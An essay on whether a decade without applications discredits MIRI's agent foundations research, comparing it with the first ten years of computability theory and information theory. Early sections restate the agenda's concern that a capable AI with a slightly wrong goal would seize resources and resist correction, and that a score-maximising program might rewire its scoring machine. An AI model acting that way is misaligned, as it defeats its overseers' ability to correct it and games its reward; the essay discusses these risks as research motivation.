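# Is ten years enough to judge a foundational research programme? Agent foundations compared with earlier theories

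## The programme being judged and what a ten-year verdict means

Agent foundations is mathematical research on how an idealised agent should reason and decide. Its founders hoped it would make advanced AI safe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published the agenda in 2014, and nobody has yet used the results in a real AI system. Agent foundations is a foundational research programme, meaning a sustained effort to find the basic definitions and theorems of a subject before the subject has applications.

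Defenders of agent foundations point to computability theory and information theory, whose practical value came later than their theorems. Critics reply that many theories never prove useful, and that advanced AI may arrive before this one could. The two sides disagree about what a decade without an application proves. The answer depends largely on what the judge is trying to decide and when the ten years start.

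### What agent foundations tries to do

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), which set out the programme, uses "aligned" only for smarter-than-human systems that reliably pursue beneficial goals. Soares and Fallenstein worry that because more resources help with nearly any goal, a very capable system with a slightly wrong goal would have reason to seize resources and resist correction.

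Soares and Fallenstein did not think testing would be enough. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell ran an evolutionary search for a circuit that oscillates, and it produced a design that used the tracks of the circuit board as a radio and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would never have revealed this. Soares and Fallenstein therefore also wanted a formal understanding, meaning a precise account of the problem the system has to solve and an explanation of why this particular system solves it. The explanation has to wait until someone builds the system, but the account of the problem can start on paper, and agent foundations is the attempt to write it.

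By MIRI's own account, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky then decided that greater intelligence would not bring greater morality, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. It made foundational mathematics its focus only in 2013 and has since moved on. In its 2025 fundraiser, MIRI describes a communications team and a governance team, both working to stop the race to superintelligence. Work on agent foundations continues elsewhere, and the *Agent Foundations* page on LessWrong, a discussion site that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays, lists new posts as late as August 2026.

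MIRI chose its problems by asking what would remain unsolved even if the task were much easier. In *MIRI's Approach* (2015), Nate Soares, co-author of the agenda, gave the example of a computer the size of Jupiter with a very simple goal, to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. If the goal were instead to get a high score from a machine that gives out scores, a brute-force method would exist. The method treats every computer program up to some length as a hypothesis about the machine, discards those that contradict what it has observed, weights the rest by simplicity, and takes whatever actions they predict will score best. (AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner, works roughly like this.) The method uses only the predicted scores and never has to look inside a hypothesis. This is also its weakness, since the surest way to a high score may be to break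 open the machine and rewire it.

The program is given no score for diamond, so it would have to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world, and keep finding them after learning that atoms consist of smaller things. Soares argued that nobody could write such a program even with unlimited computing power, so the problem was a lack of understanding that faster hardware would not fix.

Locating diamond in a model belongs to what the agenda calls realistic world-models, which also covers the awkward fact that a real agent is part of the world it is modelling. The agenda's other core topics have the same flavour:

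- Decision theory asks what "the best available action" means. Suppose a program plays the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both betray, against an exact copy of itself. Standard causal reasoning holds the copy's move fixed and recommends betrayal. Yet the copy is bound to make the same move, so cooperation would leave both better off. It is much less clear what to do when the opponent runs the same algorithm in another programming language, or matches the program only 98% of the time.
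- Logical uncertainty is doubt about the consequences of things one already knows. A reasoner may have the complete plans of a complicated machine and still not know which chute the ball will fall from, because working it out takes too long. Ordinary probability theory assumes that this doubt never arises.
- Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge, concerns agents that build successors smarter than themselves. The builder cannot check the successor's every move in advance, or the successor would not be smarter. It would like to argue that the successor reasons as it does and that its own reasoning is sound, but Gödel's second incompleteness theorem gets in the way: a consistent formal system of any strength cannot prove its own consistency.

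Definitions in this field are provisional. In *About this wiki*, which introduces the views of the research group Dovetail, Alex Altair calls agent foundations pre-paradigmatic and expects most researchers to accept very few statements about it without modification. Even "agent" is only roughly defined. *My research agenda in agent foundations* describes an agent as "some kind of entity" that does something like maximising a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes).

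### Where the historical comparison comes from

Soares made the historical case in the same 2015 essay. He wrote that people are poor at predicting technology but have a reasonably good record of laying theoretical foundations decades ahead, "when we put sufficient effort into it". Alan Turing and Alonzo Church worked out a theory of computation that proved useful once computers arrived. Andrey Kolmogorov gave probability a firm foundation after centuries in which philosophers and mathematicians had reasoned themselves into paradoxes. His remaining example is Claude Shannon, whom he cites for chess rather than for information theory, the more usual comparison. In 2017, replying to a critical assessment by Daniel Dewey, of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Soares added Thomas Bayes and Judea Pearl to the list, though he had already mentioned Pearl in the comments on the 2015 essay.

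Soares develops the chess example furthest. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because a machine's steps follow by necessity and a chess player's moves do not. Shannon's 1950 paper explained how a program could play perfectly by following the tree of possible moves to its end and working backwards. No computer can search the whole tree, but trees and backtracking became the working concepts of computer chess. Soares expects agent foundations to be useful in the same way, with engineers borrowing parts of an ideal algorithm that nobody would run.

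Soares counts forty-six years from Shannon's paper to Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion. Those years are the time it took to reach mastery, so they are a weaker reason for patience than they seem. Programs that played complete but weak games were running before 1960, so a judge who looked at Shannon's idea after ten years would have found it in use.

Chess is also an easy case because its rules were exact before Shannon began. *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*, an earlier MIRI essay from 2013, says that people are fairly good at turning mathematics into engineering but much less skilled at turning philosophy into mathematics "without leaving anything out". Most of the agenda's problems are of the second kind, so Turing and Kolmogorov, who both had to make a vague notion exact, are closer precedents than Shannon on chess.

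The conclusions we can draw from the historical record depend on the reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how a new case will turn out. Soares lists only people who succeeded and does not count those who tried to found a theory and failed, so his list cannot give a success rate. His condition that the effort be sufficient makes the claim even harder to test, because a defender can blame any failure on too little effort.

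Other people start from other reference classes. The post *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* compares the field to computer science, where a good definition of computation came first. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a nonprofit that wants AI to be safe by design, argues from cryptography, where definitions and working constructions developed together. Jacob Cannell, commenting on Soares's essay, thought modern machine learning was more like computer graphics, a field of endless approximations in which nobody bothers to prove that one technique beats another. Soares replied that people could have called the rule-based expert systems of the 1970s hopelessly messy too, and that Pearl and others then found the missing theory. The historical record alone cannot settle this, because Cannell and Soares disagree about which earlier fields AI resembles.

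The 2014 agenda relies on history much less. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that application has often come before theory, and that work begun early may turn out to be irrelevant. They argue that theory *ought* to come first where mistakes could cost lives. That could be true even if foundational programmes usually fail, though in that case it would be bad news.

### Three verdicts

People who ask whether agent foundations has failed may be asking whether the theory is right, whether it is worth pursuing, or whether it deserves money ahead of the alternatives.

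A theory is right if its theorems follow from its assumptions and its definitions capture what they are meant to. Mathematicians can check the proofs within months, but whether a definition of "good decision" is correct can stay open for much longer. The lack of an application is only weak evidence against either the proofs or the definitions.

Whether a theory is worth pursuing depends on how likely it is to help and how much is at stake, so a small chance can be enough when the stakes are high. In 2017, Dewey thought agent foundations work was unlikely to help much but still favoured supporting some of it.

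Whether to fund a programme depends on what else the money could support, so the answer can change even if the theory does not. A commenter on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser asked why a rational funder should give to MIRI over other organisations in the field. MIRI had faced a similar question a year earlier, when it parted with its agent foundations team. In the comments on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, a staff member explained that the leadership did not have enough hope in the research to keep supporting it, but added that they personally considered its existence net-positive. One can therefore decline to fund research and still think someone should do it, and MIRI could have been right to stop its support even if the mathematics was good.

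Ten years without an application matters mostly for the last two verdicts. How much it matters for funding depends partly on AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a given level.

### Three clocks

"Ten years" is also ambiguous, because it can be counted in calendar years or in researcher-years, the number of people multiplied by the time they spent. Soares reported in 2015 that MIRI's research team had three members. A decade at that size comes to thirty researcher-years, which a university department of thirty completes in one year. The team's size later changed, and so did its focus. According to Malo Bourgon's *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), the institute focused mainly on agent foundations from 2013, but gave priority to a new, engineering-heavy line of research from 2017 to 2020. MIRI's 2024 end-of-year update says it then began scaling back its alignment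 research as a whole in late 2020 and 2021. Calendar years therefore overstate the effort. The smaller effort is only a partial excuse, though, because Turing wrote his 1936 paper alone.

The remaining clock starts when the thing the theory describes first exists. Gamblers had been rolling dice for millennia before Kolmogorov, whereas Turing and Church wrote before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer. For agent foundations, the starting point is disputed. If the subject is superintelligence, the clock has not started, and nobody could have applied the theory yet. If the subject also includes the AI agents now in everyday use, the clock has been running for a few years, and the theory's failure to help with them is some evidence against it. The agenda's wording only partly supports limiting the subject to superintelligence, because it promises insight into problems facing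 "almost any sufficiently advanced AI system" without specifying how advanced is sufficient.

Even when the ten years are counted in calendar time, the choice of start date can reverse the verdict. If the programme to found probability theory began with the letters Pascal and Fermat exchanged about gambling in 1654, it had produced some clever solutions but no foundations by 1664, and the foundations took more than two and a half centuries longer. If it began with Kolmogorov's axioms in 1933, its central task was already complete when it started.

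Agent foundations has the same problem on a smaller scale. If the ten years start with MIRI's turn to alignment, they end in 2013, when the institute could show toy versions of a few problems. If they start with the agenda, they end in 2024, by which time there was much more mathematics, including logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements.

Counting from the founding publication is the most workable rule, and it gives 1936 for computability theory, 1948 for information theory and 2014 for agent foundations. The rule favours the older theories, because Turing and Shannon began by publishing answers, while MIRI began with a list of questions. A fair judge has to allow for this when the comparison goes against MIRI.

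### Four questions for year ten

A ten-year review reconstructs what a fair judge could have known about a programme ten years after it began. It excludes later successes and failures, because relying on what we now know about how Turing's work turned out, for example, would defeat the purpose. Four questions cover most of what such a judge could have checked.

*Was there internal progress?* Internal progress means new theorems, definitions and solved problems that specialists in the programme accept. This is the easiest test to pass and the easiest to inflate, because the same specialists decide which problems count. A programme that fails it after ten years is hard to defend.

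*Was there outside adoption?* The judge looks for researchers other than the founders who use the programme's ideas in their own work. Citations alone are weak evidence. The evidence is much stronger when an outsider needs one of the programme's definitions to prove or build something else, because that person has no stake in the programme's survival.

*Was there an application?* People must have used the results in a working system or in practical decisions. Crude applications count, including the early chess programs, but an engineer's remark that a theory was inspiring is not enough.

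A judge should ask whether there was an impossibility theorem, a proof that the stated means cannot achieve the stated aim. Such a theorem can end a programme, but it can also be one of the programme's best results, so the judge has to ask how much of the original aim survives it. In a small example from the agenda, Hutter and colleagues had defined an attractive way of assigning starting probabilities to logical sentences, and in 2013 Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that no computer program could approximate it. Their proof closed one route to a theory of logical uncertainty, but the goal remained. A theorem that ruled out every route would be the only finding at year ten that more time could not overturn.

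## Computability theory, 1936 to 1946

Computability theory began in 1936 with an impossibility theorem. Alonzo Church, a logician at Princeton, and Alan Turing, a fellow of King's College, Cambridge, separately proved that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every logical formula, whether it is provable.

Logicians around David Hilbert had spent years looking for a mechanical procedure that would decide whether any given formula was provable, a problem they called the *Entscheidungsproblem*, or decision problem. They hoped to use the procedure to secure the consistency of mathematics. Jack Copeland and Zhao Fan (2023), in *Turing and Von Neumann*, recount that one of these logicians, Behmann, compared it to the philosophers' stone and imagined leaving the work of proof to a labourer or a machine. Frank Ramsey, Kurt Gödel and others found procedures for special classes of formula, but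 nobody found a general one. In 1927 the mathematician John von Neumann suspected that none existed, but admitted that he had no idea how to prove it. In 1931 he was still describing the problem as far too difficult.

He lacked a definition of "mechanical procedure", which was then only an informal phrase. One example is enough to prove that a procedure exists, but a proof that none exists has to cover every possible procedure, including those nobody has thought of. Church and Turing each had to define the phrase exactly before they could give such a proof.

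### Turing's machine

Turing began with a person doing sums on squared paper. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) stripped this activity down to what it cannot do without. The paper can be a one-dimensional tape. The number of different symbols must be finite, because otherwise some would differ too little to tell apart, and he argued that the same goes for the person's states of mind. The person can also take in only a few squares at once. (Nobody can see at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number.)

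Turing's machine has a tape divided into squares, a finite list of internal states and a table of rules. It scans one square at a time, and its current state and the symbol on that square determine what it does next. It may write or erase a symbol, move one square left or right, and change its state. Turing's first example has four states and prints 0 and 1 alternately for ever. In the first state it prints 0 and moves right, in the second it only moves right, in the third it prints 1 and moves right, and in the fourth it moves right and returns to the first. The blank squares between the digits are for rough work, which this machine does not need.

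A table of rules is itself a finite string of symbols, so a tape can hold it. Turing used this to design a universal machine. Given the table of any machine M, it writes down a snapshot of M (the tape, the scanned square and the state), finds the rule that applies, writes the next snapshot, and repeats, printing M's digits as they appear. One fixed machine can therefore compute whatever any other machine computes, given that machine's table.

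### The diagonal argument

The most famous limit on such machines is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever stop. Textbooks usually credit Turing with proving that no program can solve it. Joel David Hamkins and Theodor Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing Prove the Undecidability of the Halting Problem?*, point out that the word "halt" does not occur in his paper and that he meant his machines to run for ever. The familiar proof appears in a 1952 book by Stephen Kleene, and the logician Martin Davis gave the problem its name in 1958. It is shorter than anything in Turing:

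1. Suppose there is a program H that always answers correctly whether program p halts on input x.
2. A program is a piece of text, so it can serve as input to another program or to itself. Use H to build a new program, q. Given any program p, q first runs H to find out whether p halts when its input is p itself.
3. If the answer is yes, q goes into an endless loop. If the answer is no, q stops at once. On input p, then, q always does the opposite of what p does on input p.
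4. Now run q on itself. By step 3, q halts on q exactly when q does not halt on q. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

The argument is called "diagonal" because program q reverses every entry on the diagonal of a table. The table lists every program down the side and the same programs, as inputs, along the top, and each cell shows whether the program halts on that input. Program q therefore differs from the first program in the first column, from the second in the second, and so on, so it cannot be in a list that was supposed to contain every program.

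Turing applied the diagonal argument to infinite sequences of digits. He called a machine circle-free if it prints digits forever. If a machine could test for this, another machine could list all the circle-free ones and print a sequence whose *n*th digit differs from the *n*th digit printed by the *n*th machine. That sequence would be computable yet missing from the list of all computable sequences. Turing feared that such a short proof might leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong", so he gave a variant in which the machine copies the digits instead of reversing them. When the copying machine reaches its own place in the list, it has to work out a digit by first working out that same digit, so it gets stuck, even though by construction it should be circle-free.

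Turing reached the decision problem in two more steps. He first showed that no machine can test whether an arbitrary machine M ever prints a 0. If such a test existed, a second machine could apply it in turn to altered copies of M, in which another symbol replaces the first 0, the first two 0s, and so on. The second machine would print a 0 if it found a copy that never prints one, and not otherwise. It would therefore print no 0s exactly when M prints infinitely many, so applying the test to the second machine would show whether M does. The same method works for 1s, and the two results together would give the test for circle-free machines that Turing had just ruled out.

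For each machine, Turing then wrote a logical formula that describes the machine's rules and is provable exactly when the machine prints a 0 at some point. Anyone who could decide whether a formula is provable could therefore decide whether a machine ever prints a 0, which is impossible. Hamkins and Nenu consider this printing problem almost identical to the halting problem, so they think it fair to give Turing qualified credit for the halting problem.

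### The review in 1946

Turing's paper was before the London Mathematical Society in November 1936, so the ten years end in November 1946.

The judge would have had little to dispute about internal progress. Church had defined calculability through the lambda calculus, a notation for functions that does not resemble a machine. In August 1936, three months after submitting his paper, Turing added an appendix outlining a proof that his definition and Church's pick out the same sequences. Emil Post, working independently in New York, had described a worker who marks boxes in a row by following fixed instructions, and this definition also proved equivalent. The founding task was done within months, though research continued.

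The agreement mattered because no theorem could show that the definition was the right one. Turing conceded that any argument for it must ultimately appeal to intuition. When people start from such different places and reach the same class of problems, the definition is probably not an accident of notation. Logicians now use the name Church–Turing thesis for the claim that these definitions cover everything a person could calculate by rote.

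One of Turing's other definitions did need repair. He had defined a computable real number by its digits, and on that definition no single procedure can add every pair of such numbers. A machine adding 0.222... and 0.777..., for example, cannot safely write even the first digit, because a carry could come from any later digit. Turing acknowledged the problem in a correction published in 1938. The problem did not affect the machines or the impossibility results.

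Fewer researchers outside logic took up Turing's work. Thomas Haigh and Mark Priestley (2020), in *Communications of the ACM*, note that few people had cited his paper by 1945, and that Church's review, the best-known response, ignored the universal machine. The clearest case of outside adoption is a 1943 paper by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts on networks of idealised neurons. They argued that such networks, equipped with a tape, could compute exactly what Turing's machines could. Because they needed Turing's definition to state this result, their paper is better evidence of adoption than many citations would be.

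The judge could have cited two designs for a stored-program computer, which keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data, as applications. Von Neumann's *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*, circulated in June 1945, described a successor to ENIAC, an electronic computer at the University of Pennsylvania that operators had to rewire for each new job. Turing finished his design, the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), for Britain's National Physical Laboratory at the end of 1945, and the laboratory's director was promoting it in 1946.

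Neither machine existed in 1946. The first stored-program computer, a small machine at Manchester, ran in 1948, and a pilot version of the ACE followed in 1950. A strict judge in 1946 would therefore have found only designs that institutions had decided to back. Those decisions count as an application of the theory only if the designs owed something to it, which historians have debated for decades.

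### Did the theory lead to the designs?

Davis presents the universal machine as the crucial advance behind the modern computer, and Copeland has described the stored-program universal computer as a single invention of 1936. Edgar Daylight (2014), in *Communications of the ACM*, objects that this description conflates the universal machine with the stored program, and notes that Davis has also complained about this. A universal machine need not store its program internally, and the one Charles Babbage had planned a century earlier did not.

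The evidence is best for the ACE. John Womersley, who hired Turing to design it, had read the 1936 paper soon after it came out. Sir Charles Darwin, the laboratory's director, wrote that the possibility of the machine "started from a paper by Dr. A. M. Turing". Turing never mentions the paper in his own report, as sceptics used to point out, but Copeland has since found a fragment of a draft in which Turing describes modifying the arrangement in "Computable numbers" to get a practical machine and explains that the old form of memory would not do. The fragment seems to settle that Turing saw a connection. It does not show that the ACE depended on the theory alone, because Turing had also studied von Neumann's report and advised readers to read it together with his own.

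Von Neumann is the harder case, and both camps rely on the same document, a typescript of three lectures on high-speed computing that Priestley found among the papers of von Neumann's collaborator Herman Goldstine. In the third lecture, von Neumann treats the design of a computer as a problem in logic, explains the universal machine, which he calls "simple and neat", and then builds an adding circuit out of Pitts's neurons. Copeland and Fan connect this with a passage in the *First Draft* that separates the instructions for a particular problem from the general control organs that carry out any instructions they receive. The universal machine has the same division, between the table on its tape and its own fixed rules.

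Haigh and Priestley draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the lecture. Von Neumann warned his audience that the analogy with a real computer breaks down, since nobody can wait for ever for an answer. The typescript also ends before it reaches the control of a real machine. Haigh and Priestley are most impressed that von Neumann never mentioned the universal machine in his detailed writings on computer design from 1945 and 1946, even though he could explain it clearly in 1945.

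The two sides also disagree about the date of the lectures. Haigh and Priestley place them after May 1945, and so after the *First Draft*, partly because the adding circuit resembles a sketch that Goldstine sent von Neumann that month. Copeland and Fan found the lecture's circuit in von Neumann's pencilled notes, where an earlier page is dated 2 December 1944, and they match it to the minutes of a meeting in March 1945. Their evidence looks better, though the date is not on the page with the circuit. The dispute probably matters less than the effort spent on it suggests, because Haigh and Priestley accept that von Neumann almost certainly knew the 1936 paper before he began the *First Draft*, and the date of the lectures cannot show whether he needed that paper.

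Haigh (2014), in *Actually, Turing Did Not Invent the Computer*, argues that the *First Draft* would have been the same if Turing had never written his paper, except possibly for the neuron notation. Unlike Turing's paper, the *First Draft* has numbered memory locations and instructions that consist of an operation followed by an address. Several machines already ran on sequences of instructions from paper tape, and von Neumann knew them well.

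No one can prove what would have happened without Turing, but Daylight's *Turing — the Father of Computer Science* names Howard Aiken, Presper Eckert, John Mauchly and Konrad Zuse as pioneers who neither depended on the universal machine nor knew of it. As late as 1955, Aiken said he would be amazed if a machine for solving differential equations turned out to have the same basic logic as one for making out department-store bills. Davis rightly quotes this to show how badly Aiken had missed Turing's point, but Aiken had by then been building computers for more than a decade.

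In June 1946 von Neumann, Goldstine and Arthur Burks wrote a report that suggests a more modest role for the theory. They remark that formal logic makes it easy to see that some code can direct any sequence of operations the machine can perform. They then say that the decisive considerations in choosing a code are practical, such as simple equipment and speed on important problems. Goldstine later traced the remark about logic to Turing. Burks traced it to Gödel and Turing, but insisted that Turing had no influence on von Neumann's design. This evidence suggests that the designers knew from the theory that a suitable code existed, but got little help from it in choosing one.

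Computability theory prepared the way for computers in that it was ready when they arrived and at least one designer, Turing, worked from it. This is enough to support Soares's account, in which the theory proved useful once computers existed. The stronger claim, that engineers could not have proceeded without it, is poorly supported. Much of their progress depended on hardware, above all on getting large, fast memories to work, and Eckert's proposal to store data as pulses in tubes of mercury did not draw on work on the decision problem. According to Haigh, the theory became widely important only in the 1950s, when the founders of computer science took Turing's paper from mathematical logic and made it a foundation for a field that was already growing.

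### The later payoff

As von Neumann's complaint about waiting for ever suggests, the 1936 theory does not account for how long a computation takes. A problem counts as computable even if the answer would take longer than the age of the universe. Complexity theory filled this gap by studying how much time and memory a computation needs, using Turing's machine to measure both.

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns, then at General Electric's research laboratory, gave the field its name and much of its framework in *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms* (1965). They counted the steps that a Turing machine with several tapes takes to print the first *n* digits of a sequence. They proved that a sufficiently larger allowance of steps always makes it possible to compute new sequences. The proof adds a time limit to the diagonal argument. A machine with the larger allowance simulates every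 machine that keeps to the smaller one, and prints a sequence that differs from each of theirs in at least one place.

In *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* (1971), Stephen Cook studied a simple relative of the decision problem, which asks whether a formula containing only true-or-false variables joined by "and", "or" and "not" can be made true. Unlike the decision problem, this one can be solved by a mechanical procedure, which tries every combination of values. But 100 variables have 2<sup>100</sup> combinations, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, so the procedure is useless for many formulas of even moderate size. Cook showed that if a machine can quickly check proposed solutions to a problem, the problem can be quickly translated into one about such a formula, where "quickly" means in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. A fast method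 for these formulas would therefore give a fast method for all such problems. In his proof, Cook wrote a formula describing a machine's run step by step, much as Turing had done in 1936.

Soon after, in 1972, Richard Karp showed that 21 well-known problems, including versions of job scheduling and knapsack packing, are as hard as Cook's. An engineer who recognises a scheduling task as one of these has good reason to stop looking for a method that is both fast and exact in every case, and to settle for approximations. This undisputed practical application came more than thirty-five years after Turing's paper.

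By 1946 outsiders had begun to use the programme's definition of computability, and one of its founders was designing a computer, the ACE. The programme had answered its central question in its first year. A judge could therefore have assessed it then without foreseeing later developments. Leaving out EDVAC would not change the verdict, and leaving out the ACE would not change the verdict on whether the theory was right. Funding was hardly an issue, since the work had needed little more than a few salaries and some paper.

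The application was the only part of the verdict that owed something to luck. Turing's wartime codebreaking showed him what electronics could do for computing, and von Neumann took up computing because of his work on explosives. If Turing had published the same paper in 1930, the judge in 1940 would have found a solved problem and a convincing definition, but no computer to use them on.

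## Information theory, 1948 to 1958

Information theory is the mathematics of measuring, compressing and transmitting messages. Claude Shannon, a researcher at Bell Telephone Laboratories, founded it in 1948 by proving how much information a noisy line or radio link can carry. Engineers did not come close to this limit until 1993. Defenders of agent foundations therefore have a better precedent in information theory than in computability theory, where one founder was designing a computer within ten years.

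### Entropy and capacity

Shannon set aside the meaning of messages in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. An engineer has to build a system that works for any message the sender might choose, so the design depends on which messages are possible and how likely each one is. Shannon measured information in bits. When all options are equally likely, a choice between two carries one bit and a choice among eight carries three.

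When the options are not equally likely, a rare symbol tells the receiver more than a common one. Shannon counted a symbol of probability *p* as log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*) bits and called the average over all the symbols the entropy of the source:

H = *p*<sub>1</sub> log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub> log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*<sub>2</sub>) + …

In one of Shannon's examples, a source produces the letter A half the time, B a quarter of the time, and C and D an eighth of the time each. Its entropy is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits per letter. A code that uses the same number of bits for every letter needs two bits per letter. Writing A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111 takes 1.75 bits on average, and Shannon proved that no code can do better.

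Shannon calculated how much information a noisy line carries by subtracting the uncertainty that remains after the signal arrives. Suppose a line sends 1,000 bits a second and reverses one in every hundred at random. The remaining uncertainty is 81 bits a second, so the line carries 919. Subtracting only the ten reversed bits would give 990, which is too high because the receiver does not know which ten are wrong. The same method would give 500 bits a second for a line that reversed half its bits, although the receiver would do just as well by tossing a coin.

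The capacity of a channel is the highest rate that this calculation can give, however the sender uses the channel. For a channel that flips each bit independently with probability *p*, the capacity in bits per use is

C = 1 − [*p* log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*) + (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1/(1 − *p*))].

If the channel flips 11% of bits, the first term in the bracket is 0.11 × 3.18 = 0.35 and the second is 0.89 × 0.17 = 0.15. The capacity is therefore about half a bit per use, even though the channel delivers 89% of its bits correctly.

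### A proof that good codes exist

The obvious defence against noise is repetition. If the sender transmits every bit three times over the 11% channel and the receiver takes a majority vote, the error rate falls to 3.4%. Sending each bit five times lowers it to 1.1%, but takes five transmissions per bit of the message. As the sender adds repetitions to bring the error rate closer to zero, the number of message bits sent per transmission also falls towards zero.

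Shannon proved in his noisy-channel coding theorem that some code makes errors as rare as the sender likes at any rate below capacity, but that no code does at any rate above it. He remarked that one would expect the rate to fall towards zero as errors became rarer. On the 11% channel, a sender can instead keep a rate of 0.49, for example, and reduce errors by using longer blocks.

The proof is easiest to follow with a numerical example. On the 11% channel, at a rate of 0.4, each 1,000-bit block carries 400 bits of message.

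1. There are 2<sup>400</sup> possible messages. Assign each one a codeword, a string of 1,000 bits chosen by tossing a coin 1,000 times.
2. The noise will flip about 110 of the 1,000 bits. It can do this in about 2<sup>500</sup> ways, so for any string that arrives there are about 2<sup>500</sup> strings that the sender could plausibly have sent.
3. There are 2<sup>1000</sup> strings in all. The chance that a particular wrong codeword is among the plausible ones is therefore about 2<sup>500</sup>/2<sup>1000</sup>, or 2<sup>−500</sup>.
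4. With 2<sup>400</sup> codewords, the chance that any wrong one is plausible is at most about 2<sup>400</sup> × 2<sup>−500</sup> = 2<sup>−100</sup>. The receiver will almost always find just one plausible codeword, which is the right one.
5. This result is an average over all the codebooks that the coin could have produced. At least one of them must be as good as the average.

At a rate of 0.6, the sum in step 4 gives about 2<sup>100</sup> plausible wrong codewords, and the receiver cannot tell which to believe. (Occasionally the noise is much heavier than usual, so real errors are more common than 2<sup>−100</sup>, but they also die away as the blocks get longer.)

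Almost any random codebook would do, but the argument does not identify a specific good one. The sender would also have to store 2<sup>400</sup> strings, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and the receiver would have to compare each of them with what arrived. A practical code needs enough pattern for a machine to encode and decode it quickly, yet it must still behave much like a random one. Shannon conceded that, outside some trivial and limiting cases, nobody had explicitly described codes that approach the ideal. Forney's *Coding and its application in space communications* (1970) quotes a later joke among coding theorists that "All codes are good, except those we can think of." Shannon suspected that the problem was related to the difficulty of constructing anything that looks random.

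### The codes of the first decade

Shannon's paper included one working code, by his colleague Richard Hamming. It sends blocks of seven bits, of which the third, fifth, sixth and seventh carry the message. The sender sets the other three so that each of these groups contains an even number of 1s: bits 4, 5, 6 and 7; bits 2, 3, 6 and 7; and bits 1, 3, 5 and 7. The receiver checks the groups in that order and writes down 1 for an odd count and 0 for an even one. If noise has flipped one bit, the three digits give its position in binary. For example, an error in bit 6 produces 110, which is 6 in binary.

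Hamming's code corrects only one error per block. On the 11% channel it would fail on more than one block in six, because that many contain at least two errors. This is unsurprising given the theorem, since the code's rate of four message bits in seven, or 0.57, is above the channel's capacity.

Shannon's theory does not deserve all the credit for this code. Pierce, who worked with both men at Bell Laboratories, notes in *The Early Days of Information Theory* (1973) that Hamming was trying to deal with errors in relay computers and did not start from information theory.

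Other codes soon followed. In 1949 Marcel Golay published half a page describing a code that puts 12 message bits in a block of 23 and corrects any three errors. In 1954 David Muller introduced a family of codes of different lengths and strengths, and Irving Reed found a way to decode them by majority vote, which suited the electronics of the time. David Huffman's 1952 method is for compression, so *Some Useful Coding Techniques for Binary Communication Systems*, a survey report, lists it with methods for noiseless channels. Huffman's method repeatedly merges the two least likely symbols into one, and on Shannon's four-letter source it produces a code as short as Shannon's own.

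Peter Elias worked most directly on the gap between the theorem and practice. According to the National Academy of Sciences (2024) memoir of him, he came across Shannon's paper as a student at Harvard and saw at once that it was the right basis for communication engineering but needed a great deal of work before it could be useful. In *Error-Free Coding*, Elias (1954) gave an explicit procedure that makes errors as rare as the receiver wishes while still sending information at a positive rate, though one well below capacity. The procedure arranges the bits in a grid, protects the rows and then the columns with codes like Hamming's, and continues in further dimensions.

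In 1955 Elias proved that linear codes, whose check bits are simple sums of message bits, perform as well on average as completely random ones. He also invented convolutional codes, in which the encoder computes its output continuously from a sliding window of recent message bits. *A Class of Binary Signaling Alphabets*, a Bell Laboratories paper, noted that Elias's result on linear codes was another existence proof.

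### Measuring the distance to the limit

Radio engineers compare signal strengths in decibels (dB). Ten decibels is a factor of ten in power, and three is roughly a factor of two. For a channel of bandwidth W with steady random noise, Shannon's formula for capacity is

C = W log<sub>2</sub>(1 + S/N),

where S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. An engineer can use it to work out the least energy that any code could spend on each bit.

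In *Channel Coding*, Costello and Forney (2006) calculate how much power a perfect code could save at an error rate of one bit in 100,000. Without coding, the energy per bit has to be 9.6 dB above the noise level. The theoretical minimum, given unlimited bandwidth, is 1.6 dB below it. A perfect code would therefore reduce the power needed to send the same data by 11.2 dB, to a thirteenth.

The codes known in 1958 saved little of this. With a decoder that first rounds each received signal to 0 or 1, a 31-bit Hamming code saves 0.9 dB, a Reed–Muller code of the same length saves 1.6 dB, and the Golay code saves 2.3 dB. Even the Golay code leaves almost 9 dB unsaved, a factor of nearly eight in power. Costello and Forney made these calculations much later, but an engineer could have made them in 1958, because the formula and the codes were in print by then.

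### The review in 1958

Shannon's paper appeared in two parts, in July and October 1948, so the ten-year assessment falls at the end of 1958. Shannon told Pierce that he had been working towards the theory since 1940. Starting from that date would leave less work to assess, but the ten years run from publication here, as they do for Turing.

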